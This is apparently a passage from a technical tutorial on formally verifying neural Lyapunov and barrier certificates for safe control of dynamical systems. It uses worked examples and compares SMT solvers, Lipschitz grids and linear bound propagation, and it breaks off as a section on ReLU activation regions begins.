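# Formal Verification of Neural Certificates for Safe Control: Offline Proof, Runtime Checking and What Each Guarantees

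## Certificate functions and what it means to verify one

A neural certificate is a neural network that assigns a number to every state of a controlled system, such as a drone, a car or a satellite, to prove something about how the system behaves. The idea predates neural networks. Lyapunov functions, which have been around for more than a century, prove that a system settles at a target, and the more recent barrier functions prove that it never enters a set of forbidden states. Both proofs hold only if certain inequalities are true at every relevant state. Verifying a certificate means establishing those inequalities, which is difficult when the function has thousands of learned parameters.

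### The closed-loop system

The state x of a system is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment. For a pendulum these are the angle and the angular velocity. The dynamics are the rule by which the state changes, which Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, write as

dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here u is the control input (say, the torque at the pivot), f describes how the system moves without input, and g describes how the input affects that motion. A controller π picks the input from the state, u = π(x). Substituting this into the equation gives the closed-loop system dx/dt = F(x), with F(x) = f(x) + g(x)π(x), so the state's rate of change depends only on the current state. A run is the path x(t) that this system follows from some starting state.

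Safety and stability are properties of a system's runs. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) defines a system as safe if no run from a given set of initial states reaches a given set of unsafe states, and as asymptotically stable if every run from those initial states converges to the goal.

A system with a single state variable is enough to show the whole machinery. Let the uncontrolled system be dx/dt = x³ + u. With no input, any state other than zero moves away from zero, faster and faster. The controller u = −x turns this into

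dx/dt = −x + x³,

a system that Tedrake (2024), in *Underactuated Robotics*, his course notes at MIT, uses to show how a Lyapunov function can establish which starting states lead to the target. Close to zero the term −x dominates and pulls the state back. At x = 1 and x = −1 the two terms cancel, and further out the cubic term wins: a run from x = 1.1 goes to infinity in about 0.88 units of time. Let the initial states be those with |x| ≤ 0.5 and the unsafe states those with |x| ≥ 0.9. Anyone can solve this equation by hand, so it does not really need a certificate. Most nonlinear systems have no such solution; even the damped pendulum has none that would settle the matter by inspection.

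### Barrier functions

A barrier function B maps states to numbers. Henzinger and colleagues require it to meet three conditions:

1. The initial-set condition: B(x) ≥ 0 at every initial state.
2. The unsafe-set condition: B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state.
3. The derivative condition: ∇B(x)·F(x) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0 at every state where B(x) ≥ 0.

The expression ∇B(x)·F(x) is the Lie derivative of B, the rate at which B changes as the system moves through x. Peruffo, Ahmed and Abate (2020), in *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models*, write it out as the sum of the partial derivatives ∂B/∂xᵢ, each multiplied by Fᵢ(x). Computing it takes the state and the dynamics and nothing else. Nobody has to solve the differential equation, and this is why certificates are worth having: a question about infinitely many runs of unlimited length becomes an inequality at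 each state. (Peruffo and colleagues use the opposite signs, with B ≤ 0 on the initial states. Nothing hangs on the choice, but it is easy to trip over when comparing papers.)

The function α belongs to class K, which *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines as the continuous, strictly increasing functions with α(0) = 0; "extended" class K functions also accept negative arguments. Including α loosens the condition. Without α, B could never fall anywhere in the set, so no run could leave a level set of B once inside it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) reject this requirement as needlessly strong in *Control Barrier Functions*. With α, B may fall quickly while it is large, but the permitted rate shrinks to zero as B does, so a car, for example, may drive towards a wall if it slows down on the way.

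For the running example take B(x) = 0.64 − x² and α(s) = s. B is at least zero exactly when |x| ≤ 0.8.

On the initial states x² is at most 0.25, so B is at least 0.39. On the unsafe states x² is at least 0.81, so B is at most −0.17. That leaves the derivative condition. The gradient of B is −2x, and the Lie derivative is

−2x(−x + x³) = 2x² − 2x⁴.

Adding α(B(x)) = 0.64 − x² gives 0.64 + x² − 2x⁴, which must not be negative for |x| ≤ 0.8. This expression is concave in x², so its minimum is at an endpoint of the interval. The expression equals 0.64 at x = 0 and 0.4608 at |x| = 0.8. All three conditions hold, so B is a valid certificate.

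Why does that prove safety? Follow B along a run and write b(t) for its value at time t. With α(s) = s the derivative condition becomes db/dt ≥ −b. It follows that the product of eᵗ and b(t) never decreases, and hence that b(t) ≥ b(0)e⁻ᵗ. A quantity that starts above zero and shrinks no faster than an exponential never reaches zero. The run therefore never arrives at a state with negative B, and every unsafe state has negative B. The set where B ≥ 0 is an invariant set: the closed-loop system does not leave it. (In the example the Lie derivative is itself non-negative for |x| ≤ 0.8, so B does not fall at all, and a run that starts within 0.5 of zero stays there.)

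This argument has a gap at b(0) = 0. One counterexample is the system dx/dt = 1 with the single initial state x = 0, the unsafe states x ≥ 1, and B(x) = −x². B is zero at the initial state and negative on the unsafe set. The derivative condition also holds, because the only state with B ≥ 0 is x = 0, where the Lie derivative and α(B) are both zero. But the run enters the unsafe set after one unit of time. Yu and colleagues state their safety theorem for α(s) = s without excluding this case, so the theorem needs a condition that does.

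The problem is that the gradient of B vanishes on the boundary, where B = 0. The Lie derivative there is zero whichever way the system moves, so the condition constrains nothing. The classical remedy goes back to a 1942 paper by Mitio Nagumo, which Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. In the version that Ames and colleagues give, if the gradient is nowhere zero on the boundary, the set is invariant exactly when the Lie derivative is non-negative at every boundary point. They add that an earlier paper relied on the gradient requirement in its proof without stating it.

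Another option, from *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019), is to drop the gradient requirement and impose the derivative condition on an entire open region around the set, including states where B is negative. The paper illustrates the danger of checking only the set itself with dx/dt = −1 and B(x) = x³. With α(s) = 3s^(2/3) for s ≥ 0, the derivative condition holds at every state where B ≥ 0, yet every run leaves the set. Even a run that starts with B well above zero leaves, because this α rises infinitely steeply at zero and so allows B to reach zero in finite time. Choosing α(s) = s prevents this.

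The running example is safe in all three respects. The gradient has size 1.6 at the boundary points ±0.8, the derivative condition holds beyond them, to |x| ≈ 0.93, and B is strictly positive on the initial states.

The proofs also require the closed-loop dynamics to be locally Lipschitz, meaning that near any state F changes at a bounded rate. This guarantees exactly one run from each state, but the run may not last forever, as the escape from x = 1.1 shows. Ames and colleagues therefore define invariance only for as long as the run exists. If the invariant set is closed and bounded, as it is here, a run that starts in it cannot blow up, so it lasts forever. The proofs also require B to be continuously differentiable. Networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs) have kinks in their graphs, so verifiers for these networks need modified conditions at the kinks.

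In principle, the conditions are hardly too strict. Ames and colleagues report a converse result that if a controller keeps a closed and bounded set {B ≥ 0} invariant, and the gradient of B does not vanish on the boundary, then B meets the derivative condition on that set for some α. A candidate that fails with one α may therefore pass with another.

### Lyapunov functions

A system can be safe without reaching its target. For example, a system that never moves is safe from any initial state outside the unsafe set. Proving that a system reaches its target requires a Lyapunov function V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and whose Lie derivative is negative everywhere except at the target.

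In their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) suggest thinking of V as a generalised energy that the system keeps losing until it comes to rest. Convergence can be proved by contradiction. Along a run, V decreases and cannot go below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, the run would stay among states where V lies between c and its starting value. If those states form a closed and bounded set, the Lie derivative has a largest value on that set, and that value is negative. V would then fall at some minimum speed and drop below c in finite time, a contradiction. So c is zero, and the run converges to the only state where V is zero.

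The proviso about a bounded set matters because a run can leave a region even if V decreases throughout it. Tedrake therefore states the theorem for a bounded sublevel set, the states with V(x) ≤ ρ for some number ρ. A run cannot leave such a set without V increasing. If the Lie derivative is negative everywhere in the set except at the target, every run that starts in the set converges to the target.

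In the running example, V(x) = x² has the Lie derivative 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 1. For any ρ below 1, the set x² ≤ ρ is bounded and meets the requirement, and every state with |x| < 1 belongs to such a set. Every run that starts with |x| < 1 therefore converges to zero. The bound on |x| cannot be raised, since a run that starts at x = 1 stays there.

Strict decrease can be hard to obtain. The mechanical energy of Tedrake's damped pendulum, for example, falls at a rate proportional to the square of the angular velocity, so the rate is zero at the top of each swing, where the pendulum is momentarily at rest. A function that never increases proves only that runs starting near the target stay near it. To prove convergence, Tedrake also needs LaSalle's theorem and the fact that the pendulum cannot stay at rest away from an equilibrium.

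The barrier function above is 0.64 − V. Dawson and colleagues point out that, more generally, each sublevel set of a Lyapunov function yields a barrier function. This helps with safety only if one of those sets contains the initial states and no unsafe states.

### Why certificates are now neural networks

Everything so far assumed that a suitable B or V was available. For a stable linear system, a quadratic Lyapunov function always exists and standard software can compute it. For systems with polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares optimisation searches for a polynomial certificate by requiring certain expressions to be sums of squared polynomials. Tedrake finds this surprisingly effective in practice, but some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree. The computation also grows quickly, since a full polynomial of degree six in ten variables already has 8,008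 coefficients. Dawson and colleagues add that the optimisation problem is no longer convex when one searches for a controller and a certificate together.

Outside these classes, people built certificates by hand. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis* (2025) describes this work as case-dependent and reliant on domain expertise, and gives that as the reason for using a neural network as the template instead. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function, its size grows more slowly with the number of state variables, and the same training procedure can produce the controller and the certificate together.

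The training works as follows. Write each condition in the form cᵢ(x) ≤ 0, so that a positive value measures how badly a state violates it. For the derivative condition, cᵢ(x) is −∇B(x)·F(x) − α(B(x)). Then draw N sample states x₁, …, x_N and minimise

L = Σᵢ (wᵢ/N) Σⱼ max(cᵢ(xⱼ), 0),

where the wᵢ are weights that the designer tunes. Dawson and colleagues call this the empirical certificate loss. States that satisfy a condition contribute nothing to it. In their pendulum example they train a network with two hidden layers of 64 units on 10,000 states, drawn uniformly.

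When L reaches zero, every sampled state satisfies every condition. It is tempting to conclude that the certificate is valid, or nearly so. That does not follow. Take the running example again, with samples at −1, −0.9, −0.8 and so on up to 1, and replace B by

0.64 − x² + 0.1 sin²(10πx).

The added ripple and its slope are zero at all 21 samples, so the new function and its Lie derivative agree with those of B there, and the loss is exactly zero. At x = 0.725, between two samples, the function is about 0.16 and its Lie derivative is about −0.58, so the derivative condition fails by a wide margin. A finer grid would detect this ripple but miss a narrower one.

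Gradient descent may rarely produce anything so contrived, but the gaps between samples are large in practice. Ten thousand points in the pendulum's two dimensions correspond to a grid of 100 by 100. In the six dimensions of Dawson and colleagues' satellite example, they correspond to fewer than five points per axis. Peruffo and colleagues also ran into a more ordinary failure. Their derivative condition applies only where B = 0, and a random sample practically never falls exactly there, so they penalise violations in a narrow belt around that boundary. Training then tended to produce candidates whose belt contained no samples, which lowered the loss because there was nothing left to penalise.

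Dawson and colleagues conclude that zero loss is statistical evidence that a certificate is valid but does not guarantee it. Turning samples into a proof requires either information about the states between them, such as a bound on how fast the functions can change, or a method that reasons about whole regions at a time. Abate (2025) explains in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* that samples suffice to train the network, but a solver with full knowledge of the model must then extend the result to all states.

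### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier takes a certificate, a closed-loop system and a region of states, and accepts or rejects the certificate. It is sound if acceptance implies that the certificate's conditions hold at every state in the region. It is complete if, given enough time, it accepts every valid certificate.

Either property is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. A safety proof needs soundness, whereas a lack of completeness means wasted effort and the rejection of some good certificates. Peruffo and colleagues use solvers that are always correct when they report that no violation exists. One of them, dReal, works up to a numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may not be real.

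Verification can be both sound and complete for some classes of network, but it is computationally hard. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) derives sound and complete tests for Lyapunov functions built from ReLU networks and shows that the verification problem is co-NP-complete. Roughly, a single state that violates the certificate's conditions is a short proof that the certificate is invalid, but unless P = NP, no algorithm can decide every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

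The word "complete" has other meanings in related work. Peruffo and colleagues disclaim completeness for their whole procedure of training and checking, because its search might never find a valid certificate even where one exists. Abate uses the term for proof rules, where it means that every system with the property has a certificate of the required kind. He calls completeness for probabilistic programs a newer and less explored area.

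### Four different claims

People often say that a system "has been verified" or "is running safely," which could mean that the certificate is valid, that the controller is safe, that this particular run is safe, or that no alarm has gone off.

A valid certificate implies a safe controller, given the regularity assumptions above and a model that matches the system, but the converse does not hold. If the constant in the running example is changed from 0.64 to 0.2, B is negative at the initial state x = 0.5. This makes the certificate invalid, although the controller is unchanged and as safe as before. Rejecting a certificate therefore shows that a proof has failed, but not necessarily that anything is wrong with the controller. Yu and colleagues use monitors that distinguish violations of the property from violations of the certificate.

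If a controller is safe, every run from the initial states is safe, but one safe run is little evidence that the controller is safe. With the weaker controller u = −0.2x, the closed loop becomes dx/dt = −0.2x + x³, and the two terms cancel at |x| ≈ 0.45 instead of 1. A run from x = 0.3 converges to zero and is safe. A run from x = 0.5 drifts outwards and enters the unsafe set after about 3.3 units of time, so the controller is unsafe, although the first run alone gives no reason to think so.

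The absence of an alarm is the weakest of the four, since a switched-off monitor raises no alarms either. How much it shows depends on what the monitor checks and what has been proved about the monitor. Suppose a program evaluates the derivative condition for B(x) = 0.64 − x² at each state the system visits, and the system starts from x = 0.5 under the weakened controller. The condition first fails at |x| ≈ 0.66, about 2.5 time units into the run. Until then the monitor raises no alarm and the system visits no unsafe state, although it has been heading for the unsafe set since the run began.

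## Proving a neural certificate offline

Offline verification proves before deployment that a certificate's conditions hold at every state in a region, so the result does not depend on which states the system visits during a run. The verifier searches for a counterexample, a state that violates one of the conditions, such as an unsafe state with B(x) ≥ 0. One counterexample is enough to reject the certificate, but proving that none exists is much harder because the proof must cover infinitely many states.

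### The learner and the verifier

Counterexamples are also good training data. The rippled barrier function from the previous section had zero loss on its 21 samples, but a verifier might return the state x = 0.725, where the derivative condition fails by about 0.42. Adding that state to the training set makes the loss nonzero, so gradient descent tends to flatten the ripple. The learner then produces a new network and the verifier searches again, repeating until a search proves that no counterexample is left. This loop is called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis.

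Chang, Roohi and Gao brought the loop to neural certificates in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), where they trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together. In 2021, Abate, Ahmed and colleagues released Fossil, a software tool that runs the loop for both Lyapunov and barrier functions.

The loop is not guaranteed to end, because a retrained network may satisfy the condition at the old counterexample but violate it somewhere else. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, counted the rounds for an inverted pendulum, with five training runs per type of network. An ordinary ReLU network needed 5.4 rounds on average. A Polyak-Łojasiewicz network, whose architecture forces V(x) to lie between two fixed multiples of ‖x‖², needed one round every time. Another of their networks also makes V positive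 away from the target by design, which leaves the verifier one fewer condition to check, but it needed 9.4 rounds, so that property alone does not explain the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network's result.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli found that joint training from random weights often fails, so they first train the controller to imitate a standard linear one. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, also describe the need for specially designed initial networks as a weakness of the loop. Both groups first search for counterexamples by following the gradient of the violation uphill from many random states. This quickly finds most blatant counterexamples but can't prove that there are none. The verifier needs a method that covers whole regions of states to prove that.

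### Satisfiability solvers over the real numbers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver searches for values of the variables that make a logical formula true. Here the variables are the coordinates of the state, and the formula describes a counterexample. If the dynamics and the certificate are polynomials, solvers such as Z3 can in principle decide the formula exactly, though the computation required grows steeply with the number of variables. If the formula includes sines, no algorithm can decide every such formula.

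The solver dReal, which Gao, Kong and Clarke presented in 2013, gets around this by settling for slightly less. The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0, and the solver returns one of two answers:

- "unsat": no state satisfies the formula. This answer is exact.
- "δ-sat": some state satisfies the formula once every inequality has δ of slack, so that t(x) ≥ 0 becomes t(x) ≥ −δ.

The solver cuts the region into boxes and computes a range for each expression on each box. It discards every box on which the formula cannot hold. If it discards them all, it returns "unsat". If it reaches a box so small that the formula holds on it to within δ, it returns "δ-sat".

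"Unsat" and "δ-sat" can both be correct answers for the same formula. If no state violates a condition but some state comes within δ of violating it, the formula has no solution but the loosened formula does, and the solver may return either answer. So "unsat" proves the certificate's conditions, while "δ-sat" means that there is a violation or a near miss. The user can evaluate the condition at the returned state to find out which, and if it was a near miss, try again with a smaller δ. Such solvers are called delta-complete. If every state satisfies the condition by a margin of more than δ, they must return "unsat".

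### The ball around the target

The Lie derivative of any Lyapunov function is zero at the target, so the decrease condition holds with very little margin nearby. In the running example, the Lie derivative of V(x) = x² is −2x²(1 − x²), which is negative for every state with 0 < |x| ≤ 0.8. With δ = 0.001, however, the solver can report a violation at any state where the expression is at least −0.001, which includes every state within about 0.022 of the target. A smaller δ shrinks this interval but never removes it.

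Any smooth Lyapunov function V has this problem. V has its minimum at the target, so its gradient is zero there, and F is also zero there because the target is an equilibrium. The Lie derivative is the product of the gradient and F, so it typically shrinks with the square of the distance to the target. A method that needs the derivative to be negative by a fixed margin, however small, therefore fails close to the target.

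Verifiers therefore leave out a small ball around the target. If the search covers only states with 0.05 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.8, the Lie derivative is at most −0.0049, and dReal with δ = 0.001 has to return "unsat".

This proof shows that runs reach the ball, but not what they do inside it. Suppose that training left the controller with a small constant error, so that u = −x + 0.02. The closed loop is now dx/dt = −x + x³ + 0.02, and the Lie derivative of V is 2x(−x + x³ + 0.02). For 0.05 ≤ |x| ≤ 0.8 this is still below −0.0029, so V correctly passes the same check. Yet every run from that range settles near x = 0.02 instead of converging to zero.

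In more than one dimension, the proof confines runs in the long term to a set that can be larger than the ball, because a run may enter the ball on one side and leave it on another with a larger V than it had on entry. For example, if V(x) = x₁² + 100x₂² and the ball has radius 0.05, V can be as large as 0.25 within the ball. The proof then confines runs to the set of states with V ≤ 0.25, which extends to x₁ = 0.5, ten times the ball's radius.

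Li and colleagues deal with this by leaving out a sublevel set of V instead of a ball. They choose two levels c₁ < c₂ and a rate κ > 0, and verify that ∇V(x)·F(x) ≤ −κV(x) wherever V lies between the two levels. They also verify that the system does not leave the surrounding box through any face at a state with V ≤ c₂. Both sublevel sets are then invariant. Every run that starts in the outer set reaches the inner one within time ln(c₂/c₁)/κ, because V shrinks at least as fast as e^(−κt) between the two levels. In the running example, with c₁ = 0.0025, c₂ = 0.64 and κ = 0.72, the bound is 7.7 units of time.

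They add that the inner set is small in practice, so the theorem "essentially" proves convergence from the whole outer set. The controller with the constant error shows that the gap between "essentially" proving convergence and proving it can be large. Ledesma Martin and Pauli note more explicitly that a proof leaving out a neighbourhood of the target does not establish asymptotic stability. Yet their theorem about certified regions assumes that V decreases at every state except the target, which their verifier has not shown. The regions they report are best read as those from which runs reach a small neighbourhood of the target.

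A separate argument can cover the part that the verifier left out. If F is zero at the target and the linear approximation of the system there is stable, then all runs from some neighbourhood of the target converge to it. The argument must then show that this neighbourhood contains the part left out. In the running example, the linear approximation is dx/dt = −x, which is stable. The controller with the constant error fails the first condition, because F(0) = 0.02.

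### Grids with a Lipschitz constant

As the previous section showed, checking a function at sampled states proves nothing about the states in between unless we know how fast the function can change. A Lipschitz constant bounds that rate. Let h(x) be the expression that must not be negative, such as the left-hand side of the derivative condition. A number L is a Lipschitz constant for h if the values of h at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states.

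Suppose a grid covers the region so that every state is within a distance τ of some grid point, and h is at least c at all the grid points. Between a grid point and any state x within τ of it, h can drop by at most Lτ, so h(x) ≥ c − Lτ. If Lτ ≤ c, the condition holds everywhere in the region.

For the barrier function B(x) = 0.64 − x², the expression is h(x) = 0.64 + x² − 2x⁴. On the set |x| ≤ 0.8, the magnitude of its slope is at most 2.5. Every state in the set is within 0.2 of one of the four points −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the smallest value of h at these points is about 0.677. So h is at least 0.677 − 0.5 = 0.177 on the whole set, which proves the derivative condition with four evaluations. The same test does not certify the rippled version. Its h has slopes above 70, so with 21 samples at a spacing of 0.1, the sampled values would have to exceed 3.5, but they stay below 0.8.

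This argument is simple and needs no special solver. Its weakness is the number of points. With a spacing of c/L, a cube with sides of length 1 in d dimensions needs about

(L/c)^d

points. For L/c = 100 that is 10,000 points in two dimensions and 10¹² in six, the dimension of the satellite example in the survey by Dawson and colleagues. At a million evaluations per second, 10¹² points take almost twelve days. An eight-dimensional system with the same ratio would take over 300 years.

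The proof needs a true upper bound on the Lipschitz constant L, so an estimate from samples is not enough. Multiplying the norms of the weight matrices gives such a bound for a tanh or ReLU network, but it is usually very loose. The Lie derivative also involves the network's gradient, so L must account for how fast that gradient changes. In six dimensions, a constant that is ten times too large requires a grid with a million times as many points. The argument fails for ReLU networks in continuous time, because their gradient jumps at the kinks and the Lie derivative therefore has no Lipschitz constant.

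### Linear bounds, and splitting where they are too loose

A single constant L covers the steepest part of the region and charges the same price everywhere else. Linear bound propagation instead computes a separate bound for each part of the region, directly from the network's weights. A network with one input and two ReLU neurons is small enough to do by hand:

N(x) = 1.2 − 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.5), where ReLU(y) = max(0, y).

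The task is to prove that N(x) > 0 for −1 ≤ x ≤ 1. A graph shows that this is true, because N stays at 1.2 until x = 0, falls to 0.2 at x = 0.5, and then rises to 0.7. A verifier has no such graph for a network with thousands of neurons, so it has to work with bounds.

The crudest way to bound N is to track the range of each neuron. ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and ReLU(x − 0.5) lies between 0 and 0.5, so N is at least 1.2 − 2 + 0 = −0.8. This bound is correct but too loose to be useful, because it combines the worst case of one neuron (at x = 1) with the worst case of the other (at x ≤ 0.5), and no single x produces both.

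Linear bounds keep track of x. Suppose that the input y of a ReLU ranges from l to u, with l < 0 < u. Then the ReLU lies between two straight lines:

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In N the first ReLU has a negative coefficient, so a lower bound on N needs the upper line for it, which is (x + 1)/2. The other has a positive coefficient and needs the lower line, α(x − 0.5). Together they give

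N(x) ≥ 1.2 − (x + 1) + 3α(x − 0.5).

The best choice is α = 1/3, which cancels the terms in x and leaves N(x) ≥ −0.3. This bound is tighter than −0.8 but still not enough for a proof.

We therefore split the interval at 0 and treat the halves separately. For −1 ≤ x ≤ 0, neither neuron is active, so N is exactly 1.2. For 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, the first ReLU equals x and needs no relaxation, so the bound becomes N(x) ≥ 1.2 − 2x + 3α(x − 0.5). With α = 2/3, the terms in x cancel again and leave 0.2, the true minimum. Both halves now have positive lower bounds, which completes the proof. Using ranges alone would still give a lower bound of −0.8 on the right half.

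Splitting the region helps for two reasons. Some neurons are always on or always off in the smaller region, so they are exactly linear there. For the other neurons, the gap between the two bounding lines shrinks.

In a deep network, the verifier works backwards from the output. It replaces the activations of the last layer with lines to get a bound in terms of the previous layer, and repeats this until only the input x remains. It finds the ranges l and u of the inner neurons beforehand by applying the same procedure to each neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once.

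Branch and bound turns this into a complete search. The verifier keeps a list of boxes and computes a lower bound on each. It drops every box with a positive bound and cuts the others in two. It can cut along the longest edge or along the coordinate with the largest product of edge length and slope in the linear bound. Li and colleagues say users often prefer the second rule, which picks the coordinate that contributes most to the variation of the bound. When the list is empty, the condition holds on the whole region, provided rounding errors have not made any bound invalid.

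The derivative condition applies only where B(x) ≥ 0, and that set is rarely a box, so the verifier checks "B(x) < 0 or h(x) ≥ 0" on a box that contains it. A sub-box is finished once the bounds prove that one of these inequalities holds throughout it. Sub-boxes that cross the boundary B = 0 take the most work, because there h must also be non-negative slightly outside the set.

### Bounding the Lie derivative

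In continuous time, h contains the Lie derivative, which multiplies the gradient of the network by the dynamics. Linear bounds on each factor do not directly give linear bounds on the product. Multiplying the ranges of the factors would bound the product, but this again discards the information that both factors depend on the same x.

A better bound comes from a small piece of algebra. Let p be at most p_max and q at most q_max. Then (p_max − p)(q_max − q) is not negative, and expanding it gives

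pq ≥ p_max·q + q_max·p − p_max·q_max.

The right-hand side is linear in p and q, so substituting bounds on p and q that are linear in x gives a bound that is also linear in x. The lower ends of the two ranges give another inequality of the same kind. Both inequalities are part of the McCormick relaxation, which is named after Garth McCormick and comes from his 1976 paper.

Take the running example for 0.6 ≤ x ≤ 0.8. The gradient p = −2x runs from −1.6 to −1.2, and the dynamics q = −x + x³ run from −0.384 to −0.288. Multiplying the ranges shows that the Lie derivative is at least 0.3456. The inequality above gives

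pq ≥ −1.2q − 0.288p − 0.3456.

Since q has a negative coefficient, it needs a linear upper bound. q is convex on this interval, so it lies below its chord, 0.48x − 0.672. Substituting the chord for q and −2x for p cancels the terms in x and leaves a lower bound of 0.4608. Here the bound equals the exact minimum of the Lie derivative on the interval. Usually there is a gap between the two, and the verifier has to split the interval.

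The gradient of a neural certificate is a product with one factor per layer, and each factor is the layer's weight matrix multiplied by the slopes of its activation functions. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025), Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues bound these slopes by lines and multiply the factors together one layer at a time, applying the McCormick relaxation at each step. They replace the dynamics by a first-order Taylor approximation plus a bound on its error, then apply the relaxation once more to combine the gradient with the dynamics. Li and colleagues get the same kind of bound by writing the gradient computation as additional steps of the network, so their verifier can treat it like any other function.

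Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions. Unlike the barrier functions used so far, these need only some permitted input u at each state to satisfy the derivative condition. Because the expression is linear in u, the best input always lies at an end of its permitted range, so the verifier needs to consider only those ends. *Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Symbolic Derivative Bounds Propagation* (2024) gives a reason to prefer this weaker condition, namely that a check tied to one particular controller may be too conservative and reject good certificates. However, the proof shows only that safe inputs exist, and a given controller π may not pick them. Anyone deploying π has to verify the condition with u = π(x) or use the certificate to choose the inputs.

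### How far the methods reach

Vertovec and colleagues tested their method on six systems, using tanh networks and an ordinary desktop computer with an older graphics card. The method certified the whole state space in all six cases. They also ran dReal on the same networks for the four systems without a control input.

| System | State variables | Hidden layers | Regions examined | Linear bounds | dReal |
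|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier 2 | 2 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.66 s | 635 s |
| Barrier 3 | 2 | 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.83 s | 1,820 s |
| Barrier 4 (drone) | 3 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25.4 s | timeout |
| Darboux | 2 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timeout |
| 2D-Control | 2 | 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.86 s | not run |
| Cart-Pole | 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not run |

Where both methods finished, linear bounds were more than 300 times faster than SMT solvers. Some of that speedup comes from the graphics card, which SMT solvers can't use well, but the user still gets the result sooner.

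In the table, verification time seems to depend on both network size and the number of state variables. The Darboux network has about fifteen times as many weights as the networks with two layers of 64, and each region took about 16 milliseconds instead of roughly one, though the number of regions stayed modest. With four state variables instead of two, each region still took little time, but the verifier examined three million of them. The systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of dimension. Still, adaptive splitting seems to reduce the exponential growth of the Lipschitz grid without eliminating it. Four state variables already took 36 minutes, and a drone that moves and rotates freely in space has twelve.

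Certifying a state space also does not prove that runs stay inside it. The formula that Vertovec and colleagues verify contains no condition on the outer faces of the state space, so a run may leave through a face where B is positive. In the drone benchmark, every run eventually leaves the square, because the drone flies at constant speed and never moves backwards for the permitted headings. The certificate proves only that the drone does not hit the obstacle before it leaves. Li and colleagues rule out such exits for Lyapunov functions with an inward-pointing condition on the faces of the box. To rule them out, a barrier function needs a similar condition or must be negative on the faces.

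Ledesma Martin and Pauli work with much smaller networks, of 321 to 342 parameters for V and 177 for the controller. Their two systems, the inverted pendulum and a vehicle that follows a circular path, have two state variables each and move in discrete time steps. V must then be smaller after each step than before it, a condition that involves no gradient and so suits ReLU networks. Their verifier uses mixed-integer programming: each ReLU that might be on or off receives a variable that is either 0 or 1, and an optimiser looks for the largest change in V over each cell of a partition. A negative maximum certifies the cell. The encoding of the networks is exact, but linear bounds stand in for the dynamics, so a positive maximum may be an artefact. (A verifier can also enumerate the activation regions of a ReLU network, on each of which the network is linear.)

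With five runs per architecture and a limit of 15 minutes, every run succeeded except one on the pendulum. The average total time, including training, ranged from 73 to 359 seconds. On the pendulum, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network certified by far the largest region, with an average area of 821 against 324 for a plain quadratic function xᵀPx. On the path-following task, the quadratic function's average area was 56, more than twice that of the best neural network. The quadratic function was also the fastest to train and verify on both systems, so a neural certificate is not clearly worth the extra effort for systems this small.

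How a network was trained affects how hard it is to verify. The bounds that alpha-beta-CROWN computes are differentiable with respect to the network's weights, so training can raise the certified lower bound instead of the values at sampled states. Li and colleagues report that, on a two-dimensional quadrotor model, verifying a network trained this way took a fifth of the time needed for one trained with the counterexample loop.

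### What a timeout means

A verifier based on branch and bound can prove the condition, find a counterexample, or run out of time. A timeout does not show that the certificate is invalid. dReal timed out on the drone and Darboux certificates, but linear bounds then proved both valid in 25 and 145 seconds, so the timeouts were due to the solver and its time limit.

In another example, Ledesma Martin and Pauli set no time limit and varied one design parameter of the Polyak-Łojasiewicz network on the path-following task. Joint training and verification succeeded for all five values. It took 45 to 50 seconds for four of them and 867 seconds for the other, which would have counted as a failure under a ten-minute limit.

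A timeout also doesn't show that a certificate is nearly valid, even if the verifier has cleared 99% of the volume and found no counterexample. The remaining boxes are those where the bounds were inconclusive, so any violation must be in them. The fraction of volume cleared doesn't measure safety either, because a run can escape through a single gap in the boundary.

At least for Lyapunov functions, the verified boxes remain useful even if the search stalls further out. If the decrease condition holds on every box that intersects the set V ≤ ρ, that set is certified, except for whatever the verifier left out around the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use this by verifying the training region first, then adding one ring after another until a ring fails. They keep the largest sublevel set that fits inside the verified region. On the pendulum, this enlarged the average certified area of the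 Polyak-Łojasiewicz network from 132 to 821 without retraining.

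## Exact verification of certificates built from ReLU networks

Linear bounds are loose wherever a ReLU might be either on or off. Fixing which neurons are on makes the network a linear function, so no bounds are needed. Exact methods therefore divide the state space into pieces on which the certificate is linear and check the conditions on each piece.

### Activation regions

A neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called the pre-activation, and applies the ReLU to it. The neuron is active if the pre-activation is positive and inactive if it is negative. An activation pattern lists the active neurons, and the states that produce the same pattern form an activation region.

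The network N(x) = 1.2 − 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) from the previous section has three of them:

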